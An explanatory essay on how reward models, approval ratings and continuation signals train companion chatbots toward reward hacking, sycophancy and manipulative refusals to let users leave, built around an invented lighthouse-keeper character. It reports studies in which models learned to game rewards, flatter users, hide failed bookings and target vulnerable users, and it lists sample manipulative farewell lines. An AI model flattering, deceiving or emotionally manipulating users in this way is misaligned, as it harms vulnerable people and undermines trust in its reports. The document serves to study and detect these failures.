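Six of the eight versions improved both measures. Nie and colleagues report seven, but version 8 slightly reduced breadth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. That is still a strong record for a product already in wide use.

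Better replies account for only part of the engagement gains. Version 9 introduced images on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10's characters began sending images unprompted. Version 13's 19-point gain in depth may look large partly because version 12 was a failure, but even if Meta used version 12 as the baseline, that would explain only about three of those points.

### What a week can't show

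A one-week test result usually matches the direction of the long-term effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, most from online platforms, largely agreed that a short-term gain rarely becomes a long-term loss. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

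The size of an effect is less certain because it can change over time. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow. On social media, a change in content ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds up smoothly, only about 15% of the eventual change is visible on day seven.

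Changes in content quality are one of the main exceptions to the rule that short-term and long-term effects have the same direction. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A character who ends every story on a cliffhanger resembles clickbait, so reversals may be more common in engagement training than in ordinary product changes.

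Short tests also over-represent heavy users, because someone who visits Ilse every other month will probably miss the test week. Novelty can also affect the results. MiniMax, which develops role-play models, saw activity drop sharply after the twentieth turn of a conversation and took this as a sign that shallow role-play depends on novelty.

Engagement figures don't measure users' feelings. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that distress at being separated from the AI rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week. Users grew more attached to AI designed to seek a relationship, even as the quality of the relationship declined.

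### Version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest reward-model win rate on user traffic, at 70.7%. Its win rate on internal traffic was only 43.7%, so the old version scored higher more often there. Real users were no more likely to be active, and those who were active did slightly less. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the user traffic used to train its reward model.

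Meta keeps its pairwise reward model out of reinforcement learning to use it as a second check, but this check did not detect the problem. The pairwise model ranked version 12 higher in 66.8% of comparisons, probably because it shared many of the pointwise model's errors.

Nie and colleagues also describe a surge of emojis in versions 11 and 12, but their appendix doesn't show one. Emojis appeared in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% for version 10 and 22.7% for version 8. Replies with emojis may have contained more of them, but version 11 had a similar share and did very well with users. Another possible cause is the training reward. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason not to use predicted user reactions, which have known biases, as direct rewards. This suggests that version 12 was trained on them.

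After this failure, Meta decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. This rule of thumb is based on a few releases, and Meta's own results don't fit it very well. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful. Version 12 stands out more clearly by the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for the next largest. One failure can't establish either rule, so it seems best to read a model's replies before releasing it if the win rate is high or the gap is wide.

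### Why the score and the quality separate

Over-optimization happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the quality it stands for has stopped rising or begun to fall. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Early in training, a model can often raise its score by writing better replies. Later, those improvements become harder to find, and exploiting the bias may be easier.

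Suppose annotators liked Ilse's remark about the gulls, so the reward model adds half a point to any reply that mentions them. At first this helps, because a reply about gulls is better than one about her wonderful day. But with more training, the gulls appear in every reply. The usual drift penalty may not prevent this. If the starting model mentions gulls in 5% of replies, mentioning them in every reply adds about log 20, or 3 nats, to the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, the added penalty is 0.3 points, which is less than the 0.5-point bonus. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that severe over-optimization routinely occurs even with strict KL limits.

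*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) shows over-optimization in counseling and creative writing, which, like role-play, lack a correct answer. The researchers trained a Qwen model against a preference reward model for 200 steps. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counseling test peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the score on a writing test fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever their subject. A single "Okay" is harmless, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time is unlikely to penalize the repetition.

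Baldo and colleagues retrained the counseling reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits they had found, but this did not solve the problem, as the policy then exploited mostly different habits. Training on several turns of conversation didn't prevent the decline either.

Models learn to exploit some reward biases sooner than others. Wang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a bonus for one chosen feature at a time and recorded when it began to exploit the bonus. In medical answers, it exploited blessing phrases from about step 68 but self-praise only from about step 460. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, but self-praise was more common in bad ones, so learning to give better answers also discouraged self-praise. The evidence covers only one model and six successful runs, but it suggests that models will first learn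 to exploit habits that fit naturally into good replies. In a companion app, these could include kind words and questions about the user's day.

### How a habit survives in the conversation

A habit can spread even if the reward model doesn't directly favor it. In Meta's emoji experiment, described earlier, the character model more than doubled its use of emojis even though the text the reward model scored contained none. A language model predicts each token from everything before it, so if Ilse has used a heart in her last three replies, another heart becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen this copying when replies with hearts score well for other reasons.

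Those other reasons make the result harder to interpret. Emojis tend to accompany excited wording and exclamation marks, which remained in the reward model's input. Repeating the experiment with emojis also removed from the conversation histories would help separate the two explanations.

Research on speech models supports the idea that copying plays a part. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it hadn't appeared. The more often the researchers inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

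Habits can also pass from one version of a model to the next, because Meta trains on recent conversations, which contain the previous model's replies. Nie and colleagues found that "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown" each recurred at a rate of 3% to 4%. They built a program that removed such phrases from the fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning prompts, which reduced repeated phrases in live traffic by 60%.

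The same copying can make a model look better in a test than it is. *Echo-N1* first tested its companion model on conversations with 15 rounds of human-written history. It found that models could imitate the style of that history, so it added tests without any. A test of Ilse should also include conversations that start from her first greeting, with only her profile to guide the model.

### Detecting it during training

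The most direct check is to score the same replies with a judge that the policy has never trained against. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family, and the two judges' scores diverged. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used three outside judges to check only the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. In medical training with a weak judge, the share of these gains that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

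Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. The model writes replies with the scoring rubric in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric:

gap = average per token of log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, rubric)

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked. The training reward did not indicate this peak. Nobody has shown that this check works for role-play, and the gap would still look reassuring if the rubric were bad.

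An AI agent can also search the training logs. Wang and colleagues' agent compares early replies with late ones, guesses which habit has spread, and then narrows down when it began. The best version's estimate of when the habit began was off by an average of 20 steps, while monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

Baldo and colleagues correct over-optimization during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 replies and can add a penalty for a pattern that seems to earn high reward. A second model then checks every reply for the penalized patterns. The final counseling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the writing score was 60.5 instead of 54.8. The method can only respond to habits that have already appeared, and it would need care in role-play, where a repeated phrase may be part of a character. Ilse's frequent mentions of fog probably come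 from her profile, but the model has a habit if a pirate and a schoolteacher often mention fog too.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) lists typical tricks that models use to raise their reward in dialogue training: overlong replies, needless confirmation of what the other person said, and word-for-word repetition of recent turns. A length-based reward led to new tricks, but all of them worked less well on a stronger judge that the researchers had kept out of training.

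A team can check for most of these problems with simple counts at every saved version of the model:

| Warning sign | What to check | How it might look with Ilse |
|---|---|---|
| Scores diverge | Win rates on different kinds of traffic, with outside judges and with people | The reward model strongly prefers the new Ilse, but annotators see no difference |
| Phrases spread | Openings, endings and unusual words across many characters | She and a pirate both end their stories with gulls |
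| Style changes suddenly | Length, emojis, exclamation marks and questions | Her average reply grows from 17 words to 40 |
| Replies echo the conversation | Overlap with the last few turns | She repeats the visitor's news before responding to it |
| Loops | Share of replies that reach the length limit | She says "Fog." until the app cuts her off |

When several of these signs appear together, the easiest remedy is to restore an earlier saved version of the model. In Baldo and colleagues' counseling run without penalties, this would have recovered the peak score of 3.69, though finding that peak required a test other than the reward.

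## How approval signals train flattery

A visitor shows Ilse a poem about the sea and asks what she thinks of it. The second verse is bad, and she would say so. Many visitors would rather hear that the poem is lovely. If people reward that answer even slightly more often, training can turn the difference into a strong habit of flattery.

Most research on sycophancy concerns assistants that agree with false claims, because those cases are easy to score. In role-play, a reply can also be sycophantic if it pleases the user but doesn't fit the character's personality, as Ilse's would if she praised the poem.

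### From a small edge to a large one

Suppose one in five of the model's replies to the poem is flattering, and judges prefer a flattering reply to an equally good honest one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model therefore adds 0.2 points to the score of every flattering reply. Differences in wit, detail and other qualities also spread the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

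| Method | Share of replies that flatter |
|---|---|
| One sample | 20% |
| Best of 4 | 27% |
| Best of 16 | 33% |
| Training to the optimum with β = 0.5 | 27% |
| Training to the optimum with β = 0.1 | 65% |

(The best-of-N figures assume that the other differences follow a bell curve, and all the figures assume that those differences are unrelated to flattery.)

The judges were almost evenly split, yet with a β of 0.1 the model flatters the visitor about two times in three. Although each judge's choice was noisy, the reward model adds the same bonus of 0.2 to every flattering reply. Training then multiplies the odds of such a reply by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4.

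Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. For best-of-N, it is

change in share of agreeing replies = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here A is 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't, and U is the fraction of the model's replies that score no higher than that reply. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies are over-represented near the top of the ranking. As N grows, only the highest-scoring replies matter, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing replies score lower on average.

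Flattery can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than honesty. Suppose there are ten equally common situations. In nine of them, judges choose the flattering reply over the honest one 55% of the time. In the other, where the visitor plans to row home in a gale, they choose it only 10% of the time. Flattery still wins 50.5% of all comparisons. But the reward model learns log-odds, and on that scale the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so honest replies score slightly higher on average.

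Shapira and colleagues also tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Agreement may score higher more often in companion apps, where a request such as a poem has no correct answer to raise the score of an honest reply, though this experiment can't show that.

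Shapira and colleagues suspect that the tilt toward flattery is worse when people judge replies to their own messages, because they tend to believe the mistakes they wrote. They haven't tested this idea, but it matters for companion apps, where every thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the message.

### What people's choices reward

The first detailed evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of assistant replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the results to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

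They also asked five assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, with or without a note that the user liked or had written the text. All five tended to be more positive about the same text when the user liked it. A team could test Ilse in a similar way, without having to judge a poem's quality, by giving her the same poem twice, once as the visitor's own and once as something found in a bottle. If she is kinder about it when it is the visitor's own, the model is flattering the visitor.

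In the 2023 study, best-of-N sampling with the preference model used for Claude 2 reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. On the hardest of 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a persuasive endorsement of the mistake higher than a helpful correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

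The edge looks small and uneven in newer measurements. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three human preference datasets. The last column shows the gap between "more" and "less" for replies to invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is usually wrong.

| Collection | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims |
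|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account that annotators teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has a fact right. But even a small edge is enough for the mechanism to work. Excluding ties, the chosen reply was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two collections, compared with 55% in the example above, and 52% of the time in the third. The large gap in Chatbot Arena also fits the suspicion about people who judge replies to their own messages, although the collections differ in many other ways.

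AI judges can add a similar bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validate the user's views. The researchers then used GRPO to train a small Llama model twice for each value, emphasizing the value in one run and its opposite in the other. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed wrongly with users in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposites. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing at step 1,000.

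Three points is a modest effect, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result is still a warning for role-play teams, because annotation guides such as RoleRM's make empathy a criterion for the best reply, which suits a nurse but works poorly for Ilse.

Users describe flattery less favorably than their ratings might suggest. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found ChatGPT's praise irritating, especially at the start of an answer. Others, often isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation and felt that it helped. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample can't show how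 common either view is. The posts do suggest that an average approval score combines people who would welcome Ilse's praise with people who would be irritated by it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

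The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data, and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose flattery lowers a reply's score by one point under the primary reward and raises it by two under the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.4 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2, and training starts to encourage what it previously discouraged. The primary reward hasn't changed, so a team that checked it separately would find nothing wrong.

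OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. Users seemed to like the model in a small A/B test, but that test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which favored a model trained partly on those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively.

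By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation) as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Version 12 of Meta's character model also overfitted to its reward, but its live test showed no gain in engagement, so the company could see that something was wrong. Flattery is harder to detect this way because users may like it during a short test. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, says the model became flattering because the company focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

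Both accounts come from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. It described no experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs reward probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward replies that harm them, using language models to play the users. They started with a safety-trained Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated its replies, and the researchers then trained it with KTO on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

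| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Hiding the fact that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk and at first enjoyed it | To leave out the negative consequences |
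| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the training method explores only by random sampling. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned them.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users exploitable. These users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. The result held even when the researchers didn't tell the model that those users were gullible.

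A chatbot can gain approval by encouraging only 2% of users if it can distinguish them from everyone else. Suppose encouragement gains one point of reward with an exploitable user and loses one with anybody else. Using it on everyone lowers the average reward by 0.96 points, while using it only on the exploitable 2% raises the average by 0.02. The gain is tiny, but no part of the reward offsets it. Ilse's model could find similar cues in a companion app's memory, such as a note that the visitor has nobody else to talk to.

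One of the two main safeguards the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behavior very little, but it improved the models' results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tested a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from traveling, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could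 still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. With 2% of users exploitable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. A test of Ilse would therefore need to include conversations with vulnerable users, and developers should examine those results separately from the average. Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not help much either, because when the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

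This is strong evidence that training can find and exploit this kind of approval, but weak evidence about how often real users give it. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they describe the risky-advice setting as unrealistic. They also did not find more harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps, though that training was unstable.

Evidence from real people is milder. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same period in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Training Meta's assistant on real users' heart reactions also had fairly mild effects, such as the needless goodbyes. But the published figures are averages over all users, so they couldn't show whether the model treated 2% of users differently.

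### When the character should be unpleasant

Meta's character models became more agreeable over fifteen versions. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The share of cooperative replies, meaning those that show willingness to assist instead of resisting unnecessarily, rose from under 60% to over 80%. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements, and in many cases they probably are. A character who refuses to discuss a shipwreck, for example, is uncooperative without being more realistic. Over the same period, unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, and replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%.

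For Ilse, however, a rise in positive sentiment would be a fault. Cooperation would also be a fault if it meant giving in to an insistent visitor and admitting that she loves visitors. The published averages combine cheerful and gruff characters, so they can't show whether the gruff ones softened.

The fall in instruction violations is reassuring, because Nie and colleagues count the wrong tone and lost personality traits as violations. But if few of the test conversations involved blunt characters, the rate could have fallen even if all of those characters had become too warm. If they supplied 5% of the conversations, for example, excessive warmth in all their replies would add at most five points to the violation rate, which fell by about eleven points on the broader test set. Reporting sentiment separately for characters whose profiles call for hostility, bluntness or gloom would show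 whether they had become too warm.

Villains are probably harder for these models than Ilse is. Suppose the same coast has a wrecker who hangs false lights to draw ships onto the rocks. A user playing a survivor begs him to return the cargo. He should refuse, or agree and then cheat. If he apologizes and hands it over, the user has won and may well give a thumbs-up, but the story no longer has a villain. Safety training may push in the same direction, since it teaches an assistant to avoid deceit and threats.

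Flattery can also be the right behavior for a villain. The wrecker might praise the survivor's courage to lure him back to the beach. A reward model that scores only this reply can't distinguish a trap from the role-play model's habitual flattery, because the difference appears only in later turns. Annotators need to see enough of the conversation to find out whether he springs the trap.

The simulated therapy patients recovered after a few kind words, which suggests that models soften difficult characters. But those patients weren't villains, so this is only indirect evidence about the wrecker.

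The reward model can also learn to use warmth as a shortcut. If warmth suits nine in ten of the characters in the training pairs, a model that always preferred the warmer reply would look accurate overall but get nearly every pair for Ilse or the wrecker wrong.

### Other sources of flattery

Training that doesn't use approval signals may also make a character flattering. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contribute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A companion app that fine-tunes its model on affectionate dialogue may therefore make it flattering before collecting any user ratings.

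Models also copy the tone of a conversation, as Meta's emoji experiment suggested. Ilse could match the enthusiasm of a very enthusiastic visitor, and her reply would then encourage more enthusiasm in the next one.

A system prompt can change a model's behavior quickly, without any training. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change in ChatGPT's system prompt that may have caused the flattery in April 2025. The thumbs reward could still have contributed, and OpenAI's use of a new prompt as a stopgap shows only that the company expected prompts to make a difference. In a companion app, a general instruction to be supportive and engaging could easily override a profile that calls for bluntness.

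Information about the user can also increase flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph user profile just before a message that invited wrongful agreement. When the profile matched the user, wrongful agreement rose in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The matching profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Companion apps that remember their users may therefore produce more flattery even if their models are never trained on approval.

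A developer can separate some of these causes by giving the same messages to the model before and after preference training, with the same profile and system prompt. Shapira and colleagues compared versions of an assistant in this way and found more sycophancy after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone. For Ilse, the developer could then change the visitor's tone, the remembered facts and the system prompt one at a time. If she praises the bad verse only when the visitor is gushing, the model is probably copying the visitor. If she praises it in every version, but did so less often before preference training, the developer should look at the reward.

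## How continuation signals train clinginess and resistance to goodbyes

Late in the evening, a visitor tells Ilse good night. The model produces two candidate replies:

Plain farewell: "Night. Mind the third step, it's loose."

Secret: "Night. The last keeper said that too, the evening before I found his log."

Suppose a judge who has read her profile scores each reply's quality from 0 to 1, and we also know how likely the visitor is to answer. These numbers are invented.

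| Reply | Quality | Chance of an answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Secret | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The plain farewell scores higher on quality, but the secret scores higher on continuation and also when the two rewards are weighted equally. The plain farewell scores higher overall only if quality gets more than 71% of the weight.

Chai's continuation label counts the last replies of every conversation as bad, so the reply just before a user leaves is always labeled bad, however good it was. Once a user has said good night, a reply gets a good label only if the user writes again. Sometimes that is harmless, as when the user types "night!" back. But over thousands of conversations, training on these labels leads the reward model to score replies to a goodbye highest when they keep the conversation going.

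With best-of-N, the app will send the secret whenever the model happens to write one. Reinforcement learning also makes the model write secrets more often. If 10% of the starting model's farewells contain the secret and the reward is the chance that the user answers, training to the optimum with a β of 0.1 raises that share to 94%.

Users say goodbye often enough for this to matter. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 common farewell expressions and found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in the other two collections. Among users who had exchanged many messages, the share could exceed half. If the label marks only the final reply of each conversation as bad, up to about 12% of bad labels, or 23% on Cleverbot,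 could fall on replies to a goodbye.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and said goodbye with a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative and, if so, which of six tactics it used. The examples for Ilse are invented.

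| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies | How Ilse might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | "Already? The kettle's barely on." |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the character | 21.1% | "Go, then. I'm used to being left." |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer a question | 19.8% | "Where are you going? Who with?" |
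| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% | "Pity. I was about to open the strongbox." |
| Restraint | Claims that the user can't leave | 13.4% | "You won't get far. I've untied your boat." |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3.2% | "Now, the second wreck was worse." |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

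PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59.0%, followed by Talkie at 57.0%, Replika at 31.0%, Character.ai at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of every conversation, although the abstract describes these as "real farewells".

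The count may include some replies that a user would accept as part of the story. Of the stock phrases, "I think I'll log off now" clearly means the user is leaving the chat, but "It's time for me to head out" could also be a line in the scene. A visitor who says it to Ilse might enjoy learning that she has untied the boat. The same reply would be much harder to defend if the visitor had said they needed to sleep.

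### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether these tactics work. In the first, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten minutes.

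The last column of the table comes from the third experiment, in which 1,137 other people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated whether they would stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
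| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a plain farewell did. The paper's "up to 14×" increase is in the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. People who received a plain farewell sent almost none, so the absolute increase is about three messages and 80 seconds.

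Participants also rated how curious, angry or guilty they had felt when the reply arrived, and how much they had wanted to continue for enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after Jessie said there was one more thing to tell them. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which fits with people writing a quick objection and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. These participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so guilt may still matter to someone who has talked to Ilse every night for a year.

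Such ratings can't prove that a feeling caused the behavior, but the second experiment gives stronger evidence about enjoyment because it randomly assigned 1,160 people to receive either the fear-of-missing-out reply or a plain farewell, after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The manipulative reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment almost unchanged. Chat length made no significant difference, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship.

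The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after 8 p.m. A continuation label would count all of these messages as successes, even those in which people repeated that they were leaving.

The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit. Emotional neglect had the smallest effect on time but raised the intention to quit by 24 points. A company that tracked return visits as well as messages might therefore notice the harm done by emotional neglect but not by fear of missing out. De Freitas similarly argues in an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at detecting the fear-of-missing-out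 tactic. Participants in the third experiment did, however, rate it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A newer abstract on HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat if they perceive an intent to manipulate.

The effects could be smaller in real life. The experimenters told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody was leaving because they needed to sleep or get to work. People who read one exchange with a fictional app may also misjudge what would make them quit a real one.

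### Wider tests of companion behavior

Goodbyes are only one place where a character can cling. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, tested how models respond to 368 messages that invite attachment. The messages cover 31 themes from Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as loneliness, giving the AI a name and preferring it to people. A judge model rated each reply on four traits that encourage attachment:

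- flattery or excessive agreement
- humanlike claims, such as having feelings
- presenting the AI as better than human company
- trying to keep the user talking

It also rated four kinds of boundary, including suggesting human support and admitting to being a program.

Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All four models encouraged attachment more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Phi-4 least. Of the four encouraging traits, presenting the AI as better than human company was the rarest. The researchers conclude that boundaries weaken just as users become more vulnerable. That describes Claude fairly well, but o3-mini set more boundaries with vulnerable users than Claude did.

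These were general assistants without character profiles, so the scores don't show how a companion app's characters would behave. The test also treats follow-up questions as attempts to keep the user talking, although good listeners ask them too. It used one reply per message and one judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same measures with three judges, who all gave different ratings in about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected if they had chosen at random among the three possible ratings.

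Other benchmarks separate behaviors that a single warmth score would combine. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) separately checks whether a model expresses longing, asks the user to come back or undermines other relationships. It applies these checks to ten models in conversations with adults and teenagers. *CompanionBench* (2026) distinguishes a warm tone from useful support, and role-play models rank near the bottom there despite being the most immersive.

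*EUDAIMONIA* comes closest to the problem with Ilse's secret. Its judge looks for cliffhangers, unfinished threads that give the user a reason to return, and guilt about the user's absence. But it ignores these if the user asked for a companion or a chatty friend. That exemption makes sense for a general assistant, but it would exempt nearly every character in a companion app. A team testing Ilse should remove the exemption or limit it to behavior her profile calls for.

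### Anxious characters and relationships without endings

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) analyzes two traits that bear directly on goodbyes, mapping their possible causes and harms but not testing them. The first trait, high attachment anxiety, might lead a character to send frequent worried messages, express distress when the user goes offline or react badly to any mention of other people.

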